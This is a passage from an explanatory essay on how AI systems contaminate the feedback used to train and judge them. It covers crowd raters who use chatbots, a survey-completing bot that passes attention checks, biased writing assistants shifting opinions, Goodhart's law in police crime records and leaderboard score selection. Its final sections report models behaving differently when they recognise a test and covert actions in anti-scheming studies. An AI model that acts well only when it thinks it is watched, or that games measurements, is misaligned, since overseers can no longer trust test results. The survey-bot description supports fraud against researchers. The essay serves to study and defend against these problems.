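Preference training may also cause some verbal tics. Wu and colleagues describe a study that found 21 words that had become more common in scientific abstracts and that GPT-3.5 used more than people did. Comparisons between models suggested preference training as a plausible cause, but an exploratory experiment with human raters was inconclusive.

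Training with rewards can raise or lower repetition, depending on the details of the reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compared two reward-based training methods on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. The model's repetition score was 11.51 before training, 13.58 after one method and 7.52 after the other. A developer who saw only the rise to 13.58 might suspect collapse, although a different reward could have reduced repetition.

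As with a rise in perplexity, a developer can test whether reused outputs are the cause by training a second model without them, here keeping the rewards the same. It should compare the two models' answers to the same prompts, because live users' questions may have become more similar.

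## Human feedback from people who use AI

Developers usually ask people to rate a model's answers to find out whether a change has improved them. These ratings are independent of AI only if the raters' judgements are their own. Some raters paste the question into a chatbot and submit its reply as theirs. Supervision can stop this, but it cannot undo the influence AI has already had on the opinions that other raters honestly give.

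Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, while a popular chatbot picks A only 10 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of raters let the chatbot choose for them, A gets only 45 per cent of the votes (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10). The developer then trains its model towards B, although most people prefer A. Hiring more raters would not help if the same share of them used the chatbot.

### How many crowd workers use AI

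Developers and researchers often get human judgements from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had MTurk workers summarise research abstracts. They used the workers' keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model.

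*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about 30 per cent of workers used AI on a similar task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut its use by about half. But workers who had been asked not to use AI wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords. A researcher who kept only the best summaries could therefore end up with a larger share written by AI.

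More recent estimates of AI use vary widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if someone copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, pasted text as many times as there were open-ended questions, or admitted using AI. On the same survey, these criteria flagged 8 per cent of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7 per cent of 49 on MTurk.

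Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and other definitions of AI use give very different figures. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted something. That figure is closer to an upper limit on AI use, since people also copy a word to look it up.

The answers that Xu and Malkin suspected of being written with AI differed in substance from the rest. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist when asked whom they would like to have dinner with, compared with 1 of the other 153 people. In the suspected AI answers, 11.1 per cent asked drone operators to delete people's data, compared with 29.6 per cent of the rest. A survey that included the suspected answers would understate how many people want deletion.

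Researchers often rely on weak signs of AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use, and nearly two-thirds of the 44 counted unusually fast completion as a sign of it. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than other people, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to help fill in the survey.

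### Programs that complete whole surveys

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes building a program that can complete a survey without a person. One part reads the questions, including any images and sound, and enters the answers with realistic pauses, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, chooses the answers. It has an invented identity, with an age, income, home state and political party. It also has a record of its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent.

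Westwood gave the program 20 attention checks, which are simple questions meant to catch people who are not reading, and repeated each one 300 times. It passed 99.8 per cent of the 6,000 trials. It also declined 97.7 per cent of tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as writing Fortran code. Completing a survey cost about five cents and might pay $1.50.

The program's answers could also mislead researchers by exaggerating the effect they hoped to find. In one experiment, its answers supported an American military strike 57 per cent of the time when the target was not a democracy and 23 per cent when it was, a much larger gap than the 50 and 41 per cent among human respondents in an earlier study. The program could usually identify the hypothesis the researchers were testing.

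To save time, however, Westwood generated these answers without running the part of the program that imitates typing and mouse movements. The 99.8 per cent pass rate therefore measures only the content of the answers, not whether a platform would notice how the program entered them. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) add in *Reply to Westwood* that a program would also need to maintain a credible account on platforms that check identities and devices, which Westwood did not test. One of these researchers works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

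Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave 12 tests to AI agents, to people on seven platforms and to 211 people who took the survey in person. The best clue was unnaturally fast or even typing. The five most effective tests included one for this and one with an instruction in transparent text that only a program would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five. The failure rate was 41 per cent on MTurk and 6 per cent on Prolific, which was not significantly higher than in person.

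Every agent that worked alone failed, except one whose designer knew the tests in advance and could practise on them. That agent was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Fraud of this kind would lose money, though someone who wanted to distort a political poll might still pay for it.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which Prolific funded, found fewer agents. It flagged under 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 per cent of 400 from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The flagged responses were worse than people's, while chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people, which suggests that many of the flagged responses came from older, cruder bots. Westwood objected that Prolific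 had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders check its detector. Both studies found by far the most problems on MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

Westwood recommends that survey companies disclose how often they verify people's identities, how many surveys each person may take and whether they check locations. Researchers could also recruit people by postal address or interview them face to face. But an identity check cannot guarantee that the person who passes it also answers the questions. Software that locks the screen is impractical on phones, and harder puzzles might exclude people with less education or a different first language.

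AI agents that answer surveys matter most when the survey is meant to collect facts about the world. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that an agent can fluently answer questions about a shampoo it has never used. Similarly, an agent taking an online crime survey could describe a plausible burglary that never happened.

### AI use in rating data

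Ratings are harder to check than written answers because choosing between two answers takes only a click, which may leave no pasted text or typing to examine. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their tests may miss people who use AI to help with their own answers. The problem could easily affect developers, because 58 of the 100 experienced researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey had used crowd workers to evaluate model outputs and 38 to train models.

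*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check multiple-choice labels without knowing the right answers. The developer collects a chatbot's labels for the same items, then measures how much raters agree with each other beyond what those labels would explain. Two raters who both mark as false an answer the chatbot labeled true have probably spotted the same mistake, while two who copied the chatbot show no such extra agreement. The method may work less well if raters used a chatbot whose labels the developer does not have, because their shared answers could then be mistaken for human insight.

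A reward model trained on bad ratings may score about as well on the standard measure of accuracy, which is how often it picks the preferred answer in a pair. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted preference labels and found that the reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of them were wrong, while accuracy hardly changed. Labels from a chatbot could be even harder to notice than random errors because they are consistent, so the reward model would learn the chatbot's preferences and predict them accurately.

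### Opinions that AI has influenced

A rater who doesn't use a chatbot during the task may still have formed an opinion with one beforehand. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that was biased for or against social media. Compared with people who wrote without an assistant, they were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same view.

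*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* extended this work with two experiments and 2,582 participants. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Participants' views moved about half a point towards the assistant's on a scale from 1 to 5. This happened even when they did not accept the suggested text, and most did not notice the bias or the change in their own views.

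Warning people did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that the researchers tried two interventions and were surprised that neither worked. They had deliberately biased the assistants, so an ordinary assistant might have less effect. They also surveyed people's attitudes right after the writing task, so the results cannot show how long the change would last.

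AI suggestions can influence raters in the same way. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowd workers to assign themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, to excerpts from community conversations. Workers who saw labels suggested by a language model were no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions. They did about as well as the others on questions that checked basic understanding, so those questions would not have revealed the model's influence.

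When Schroeder and colleagues then used these labels to grade the language models, the models scored higher than they had against labels from people working alone. The scores rose only because the human answers had moved towards the models' answers.

Expertise does not reliably protect feedback from a model's influence. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators agreed with a language model 43.9 per cent of the time when they worked alone and 71.5 per cent when they saw its suggestions. Some of the increase may have come from suggestions that reminded the experts of things they had missed, but a developer who used their labels to test the model could not tell how much.

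Models may also be changing how people talk. Xu and Malkin cite research by Yakura and colleagues, who found that people have become more likely to say words that models use especially often, such as "delve". Speech is useful evidence because people rarely read a conversation from a screen. But someone can pick up a word without adopting an opinion, so this is much weaker evidence of influence than the writing experiments.

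### A model that learns from people who learned from it

If a model influences people's opinions and later learns from those opinions, it can count the same evidence twice. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could make a whole population confident of something false. In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each makes a noisy measurement at every step. The people also learn the AI's current estimate, and the AI learns theirs.

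Everyone gives more weight to estimates that come with more confidence. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. At each step, confidence follows these rules:

person's confidence = own evidence + λ₂ × AI's confidence

AI's confidence = own evidence + λ₁ × total of all the people's confidence

The people mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source. Suppose there are 100 of them, each with one unit of confidence, and both trust values are 0.1. The AI gains 10 units from them (100 × 0.1), and each person then gains 1 unit from the AI (0.1 × 10). Everyone's confidence has doubled, although nobody has measured anything new.

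If both trust values are 0.11, each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by 1.21, so one unit grows to 6.7 after ten round trips. If both are 0.09, the multiplier is 0.81 and one unit shrinks to 0.12. The recycled confidence grows without limit when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With N = 101, this is true whenever both trust values are above 0.1. New measurements add confidence at a steady rate, while the recycled confidence grows exponentially, so the group settles on a value that depends heavily on its early errors. Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimates almost certainly reach the truth at or below the threshold and almost certainly never reach it above the threshold.

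Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so even a chatbot with millions of users may not exceed the threshold. The outcome also depends on how the AI combines what it learns. If it averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. This condition is met only if people trust the AI more than themselves, however many users there are.

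The people in the model also never talk to each other or check facts elsewhere, and they do not know that the AI has learned from them. Someone who knew this could give the AI's estimate less weight. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and knowledge that AI gains independently of people would work against lock-in, and that nobody knows how strong these effects are.

They also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, which played people with opinions from an online debating forum. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported them back. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. This shows that the loop can work through ordinary language as well as numbers. But the simulated people were copies of one model and were told how far to trust the authority, so they may have converged more readily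 than real people would.

### Testing the idea on ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through another website over about a year. The researchers removed messages that looked automated, extracted 5.4 million concepts from the rest and arranged them in a tree, with general ideas at the top and specific ones at the bottom. They focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

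Their main measure of diversity is

D = 1 − log R / log T

T is the number of concepts in the tree. To find R, they took pairs of concepts from people's messages, found the smallest branch containing both, divided T by the size of that branch, and averaged the results. If most pairs share only the top of the tree, R and D are both close to 1. If the tree has a million concepts and typical pairs share a branch of a thousand, R is 1,000 and D is 0.5.

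The researchers expected diversity to fall over time, and to start falling faster when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on the day of a switch would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

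Other results were mixed, especially for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Over the whole period, diversity on moral, political and religious topics fell among GPT-4's users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The effect of GPT-3.5 Turbo's second switch depended on the measure used, and one alternative measure indicated a rise in diversity. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six analyses linked new versions with lower diversity, but only two of these links were statistically significant.

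Qiu and colleagues say they have not ruled out every other explanation and do not know why the drops occurred. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, and four months of GPT-4 data were missing. OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations, so the researchers had to assume that the conversations resembled ChatGPT use in general.

A sudden drop when a new version is introduced would also not be enough to establish a loop. It could show that the new version changed what people wrote about, but new versions differ in many ways besides what they learned from earlier users. Messages are also an imperfect guide to what people believe, since someone may ask about a religion for a school essay. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to change the answers some people see.

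### Protecting raters' independence

The surest way to stop raters from submitting a chatbot's answers is to supervise them in a room where they cannot use one. Remote measures are cheaper but less certain to work. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and flagged none of them for AI use, compared with 4 of 50 people who were not asked. A difference this small could be due to chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, at least 27.5 per cent of people may still have used AI, and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation.

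Stanford GSB mentions survey software that can collect voice recordings instead of written text. Respondents can't paste a chatbot's answer into a recording, but they can still read one aloud.

Supervising raters in person is expensive, and people who can travel to a supervised site may not resemble a model's users. A developer could have supervised raters judge just a small random sample of the items that online raters judge. If supervised raters preferred answer A 60 per cent of the time and online raters 45 per cent, the developer would know there was a problem, but would still have to find out whether AI use or a difference between the people caused it.

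Supervised raters bring their existing opinions, so a developer might look for raters who seldom use AI. These people probably aren't typical, since they may be older, distrust technology or do work where AI is little help. If they rate flattering answers lower than regular users do, their age or distrust could be the reason. A fairer comparison would randomly assign some regular users to give up AI for a while before rating, much as Zhao and colleagues did to study loneliness. However, a break would not undo opinions formed over several years.

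Protecting raters from the suggestions in front of them is easier. They can record their own label before seeing the model's, and the developer can keep both that label and any revision. The first label gives a fairer test of the model, and any change shows how far the suggestion moved the rater. Asking people afterwards whether they were influenced is a poor substitute. When Wu secretly swapped people's preferences between two texts, participants missed 91 per cent of the swaps.

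People who rate a chatbot's answers can keep those answers from influencing their standards by setting the standards before they read. For a question about chest pain, a doctor could list the warning signs that a good answer must mention, then check each answer against the list. This takes longer and requires raters who know the subject. It also doesn't remove the influence of earlier chatbot use, since the doctor may have learned some of the warning signs from a chatbot.

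A developer can check later outcomes, which depend less on anyone's opinion, such as whether a repaired program still works after a month or whether a forecast came true. The developer could then give more weight to the raters whose judgements best predicted these outcomes.

But outcomes take time to appear and have many causes. If 50 per cent of people succeeded with advice from one version of a model and 55 per cent with advice from another, a developer would need to follow about 1,600 people per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. AI can also influence the outcome, as when a teacher uses a chatbot to mark an essay that a chatbot helped to write. And no later event can settle some of the questions on which biased assistants changed people's minds, such as whether felons should vote.

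## What happens when an independent signal becomes a target

Rewarding raters whose judgements match later outcomes gives them a reason to be accurate, but also a reason to influence how those outcomes are recorded. Two social scientists described this general problem in the 1970s.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that the more a number matters to social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His evidence, which he admitted was mostly anecdotal, included a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores stopped being a good measure of learning, and the lessons suffered too.

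In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it for control. Central banks trying to control inflation had set targets for the measure of the money supply that had been most closely related to national income. The relationship then broke down, often most severely for the measure they had chosen. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls Britain's experience with the system of monetary management it adopted in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted account that appears to be Goodhart's own, describes the law as a humorous remark based on limited observation. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

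Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats, because a relationship can break down when people respond to a new policy. An independent signal can fail with or without cheating. People may alter the records, developers may select or train a system for a good score, or the system may behave differently while someone is measuring it.

### How targets distorted crime records in England and Wales

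Police forces in England and Wales had targets for reducing crime. Officers could help meet them by not recording a crime or by recording it as a less serious one. Bernard Jenkin, who presented a parliamentary committee's report on the problem, told MPs that the problem went beyond inaccurate numbers to a "long crisis of values and ethics", according to Hansard's *Public Administration Select Committee Debate* (2014).

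The police figures could not reveal that officers were leaving crimes out, because an omitted crime looked the same as one that never happened. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, the national victimisation survey, can pick up such crimes. Channel 4 News' *Police accused of exaggerating drop in crime rate* (2013) reports that police-recorded crime had fallen almost twice as fast as crime in the survey over five years. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) concluded that the police figures appeared to overstate the fall.

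A news report preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to articles, says recorded crime fell by 33 per cent and the survey's estimate by 17 per cent. If the survey was right, police were recording about 19 per cent fewer offences for each crime than at the start (0.67 / 0.83 = 0.81). The ONS listed targets as one possible reason, but the gap did not prove they were responsible. Experts suggested to Channel 4 News that shops might be reporting fewer of the crimes against them, which the survey could not test because it does not cover businesses.

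*UKSA Downgrades Police Crime Statistics* (Shaw, 2014) reports that in January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" label, which showed that figures met the required standard, from police-recorded crime. The figures remained official statistics. That April, a parliamentary committee found strong evidence that police were under-recording crime, especially rape and other sexual offences, according to UK Parliament's *Why we can’t rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014). Full Fact's *Police crime figures* quotes the committee's criticism of "the subordination of data integrity to target-chasing". Regular outside audits of crime recording had ended in 2007.

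The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, then compared what victims had reported with what officers had recorded. Its report, *How effectively do the police record crime?*, estimated that forces had recorded only 80.5 per cent of the crimes they should have, leaving out more than 800,000. The survey had shown that the two sources were diverging, and the inspection found that under-recording by police was one cause.

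### Why the survey remained reliable

Nobody judged police officers' performance by survey respondents' answers. Interviewers gained nothing if a household mentioned fewer burglaries, and a commander who wanted a lower figure did not know which households would be in the survey. Campbell had noticed a similar contrast in Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, although voting had far more safeguards against fraud. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

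Ministers did have an interest in the survey's national results, and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, ran it until April 2012, when responsibility moved to the ONS. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026) notes that the move strengthened the public's perception of the survey as independent.

By July 2026 the police figures had still not regained their accreditation, except for homicide statistics, which regained it in December 2016. Recording has nevertheless improved greatly. The last column of this table shows how much the inspectorate's figures would have raised recorded crime if the number of crimes reported to police had stayed the same:

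| Type of crime | Share recorded, 2014 | Share recorded, 2023–25 | Rise from better recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crime | 80.5% | 94.8% | 18% |
| Violent crime | 66.9% | 93.6% | 40% |
| Sexual offences | 74.2% | 95.9% | 29% |

A forecasting program trained on these records could treat better recording as a large rise in violence. Removing a distortion from the data can therefore make a system's output almost as wrong as introducing one would, unless its developers know when recording changed.

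The inspections also became a target. *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2024) reports that, according to police forces, some officers recorded doubtful crimes in case inspectors marked the force down. Staff who followed the recording rules strictly could also be reluctant to cancel a crime that should not have been recorded. HMICFRS estimates that police record about 2.3 per cent of crimes unnecessarily. Over-recording is a smaller problem than under-recording, since forces still left out about 285,000 crimes in the year to March 2025, but it pushes the figures in the opposite direction.

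The survey has had a different problem, which is that too few people agree to take part. Its response rate fell from 64 per cent before the pandemic to 42 per cent in the year to March 2023, and had recovered only to 48 per cent by March 2026, according to ONS's *Improving crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026). The Office for Statistics Regulation suspended the survey's accreditation in July 2022 over quality concerns, including the response rate. According to its *OSR statement on statistics from the Crime Survey for England and Wales*, it restored the accreditation in 2024 after judging that the estimates were about as good as before the pandemic.

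It may also become more closely tied to targets. The ONS is testing whether an online survey could supply measures linked to the government's Safer Streets Mission, including people's views of the police. Using the survey this way would give officials a stronger interest in the answers, and running it online would make it more exposed to automated respondents. Campbell expected that if governments judged local services by opinion surveys, political groups would campaign to influence what people told the interviewers.

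### Publishing the best of several scores

AI developers can raise a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result, without altering any records. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site's operator, LMArena, turned the votes into a public ranking.

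Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test several unreleased variants privately and choose which scores to make public. They identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of a small model, which received scores 17 points apart.

On an Elo-style scale, a model with a lead of d points should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its votes. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants against opponents of the same strength, with 3,000 votes for each variant. A variant's share of wins has a standard error of √(0.25 / 3,000), or 0.91 percentage points, which corresponds to about 6.3 points in the ranking. The highest of 27 independent scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true score, so the company can expect to gain about 13 points by luck.

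More variants add surprisingly little. If s is the standard error of one score, the expected gain from choosing the best of k equal variants is at most

s√(2 ln k)

With an s of 6.3, this limit is about 16 points for 27 variants and 33 for a million. New votes also reduce the gain. If the chosen variant receives another 27,000 votes after release and the site combines them with the original 3,000, the expected inflation falls from 13 points to 1.3. Publishing a score based only on the new votes would remove the expected inflation.

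But real variants are not equally good, and the best scorer may have won because its answers appeal to the site's voters. Collecting more votes cannot correct that, because the voters do prefer those answers. LMArena defended private testing by arguing that it helps companies find the version people like most. That is useful to a company choosing a chat model, but less useful to someone who wants to know whether successive models have become more accurate or merely more pleasing.

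Companies can also train on data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2 per cent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received 29.7 per cent. To estimate the advantage of training on this data, they trained one model without it and another on a mixture containing 70 per cent Arena data. On ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, the win rate rose from 23.5 per cent for the first model to 49.9 per cent for the second. The Arena data did not improve results on MMLU, a broader test of knowledge.

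LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors, including in its account of how much data went to open models, and that its own policy on testing unreleased models had been public for more than a year. It also objected that the 112 per cent gain was measured by an automatic judge on ArenaHard, not by people voting on the site. That objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a model can learn the kind of question used in a test. LMArena did not deny that companies had tested variants privately. Because voters never saw the scores from those tests, they could not correct the ranking for them.

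### Models that recognise a test

A secret test whose results are reported honestly can still mislead if the model behaves differently during it than in ordinary work. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation about 83 per cent of the time. People did so 92 per cent of the time. Because the question mentioned the possibility of a test, these figures measure how well models can recognise one when asked, not how often they do so unprompted.

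Test results can mislead if a model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 model. But the trained models were also more likely to reason that someone was testing them, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert actions. The training may have helped, but the tests probably overstate its effect.

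Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of 1 per cent. If the next version recognises 96 per cent, the measured rate will fall to 0.2 per cent. The developer will see a fivefold improvement although the model behaves as before in ordinary use. Keeping the test items fixed would not prevent this, because the model's ability to recognise them has changed.

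Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, says that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, misbehaviour increased in some cases. Anthropic still judged the model better behaved than its predecessors, but concluded that Anthropic needed more realistic tests. The suppression experiment is more informative than counting the model's remarks, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. But suppression may also impair other abilities, which could explain some of the extra misbehaviour.

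By 2026, a model's recognition that it was being tested had stopped one outside assessment from reaching a conclusion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research found no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary testing. But Apollo thought the results provided little evidence either way, because the model so often said it was being tested. Apollo would have needed substantial further experiments to learn more.

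Training a model to stop mentioning tests would remove the warning, and the model might still recognize them. A better approach is to make tests resemble real work, for example by giving a new model requests that users sent to an old one. These requests are hard to distinguish from ordinary use because they came from it. But they are less independent than invented requests, since the old model's answers influenced what users asked next, and they may include few of the rare situations in which a serious fault would appear.

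### Correcting a system without losing the signal

A signal is useful only if someone acts on it, but acting on it makes it part of the feedback loop. Suppose a hidden test shows that a model flatters users. The developer changes the training, retests the model and repeats this until the score recovers. The model may have stopped flattering people, or it may have stopped only in the situations the test covers. The developer can no longer use the score to tell which happened, because they used it to decide when to stop changing the training.

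One partial solution is to keep a reserve of test items that the developer never uses for training or for choosing between models. The reserve provides a final check on a model that the developer has already improved with other tests. If the model fails and the developer uses the result to repair it, the next model needs a new reserve.

A developer with 10,000 test items could divide them into ten sealed sets and open one for each major release. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, each set would give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for all the items together. The developer would gain ten fresh checks but might miss a small decline on any one of them. Items sealed for years could also go out of date, and the developer could not use them to improve the model in the meantime.

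Limiting queries makes a test last longer. The reusable holdout does this with a mathematical guarantee, but a developer can also request only a pass or fail result before each release. Engineers then learn very little about the hidden items, so they are less able to tailor a model to them. They also learn little about what went wrong. A model that fails because it gives dangerous medical advice would receive the same result as one that fails because it cannot do arithmetic, and the engineers would have to find the fault with other tests.

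Outside custody means another organisation keeps the items, runs the tests and publishes the results. An outside evaluator discovered that the Texarkana contractors were teaching the test, and Campbell wanted governments to make such checks permanent. England's experience supports this, since police recording of crime improved after inspections began, although changes to the recording rules also contributed. But inspections are expensive, and the regulator found in 2024 that, for most forces, nobody outside the force knew how accurately it recorded crime between inspections.

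Giving custody of a signal to a separate organization is not enough to protect it. LMArena, which ran Chatbot Arena, was separate from the companies it ranked, but its rules let them choose which results the public saw. A stricter custodian could make developers register every variant before testing and publish every score, including scores for models they don't release. Companies might then test fewer experimental models or refuse to take part, because the results would reveal their unreleased work to competitors. The custodian would also need income that did not depend on pleasing those companies.

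Using several signals with different weaknesses makes a distortion in one of them easier to notice. Police records include homicides, which a victimisation survey cannot, while the survey includes burglaries that nobody reported. For a coding model, a developer might combine automatic tests with reviews by programmers and a count of the repairs its code needed six months later. The model could learn to pass the automatic tests with poor code, but this would be unlikely to reduce later repairs.

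Each extra signal costs money, and someone has to investigate when signals conflict. The Office for Statistics Regulation reported that a 2023 analysis had found police and survey figures diverging again, for reasons that were still unclear. Developers lose much of the protection if they combine all the signals into one score and train a model to maximise it, because the model can exploit whichever signal is easiest to raise. At least one signal therefore has to stay out of the score, and no bonus or release date can depend on it.
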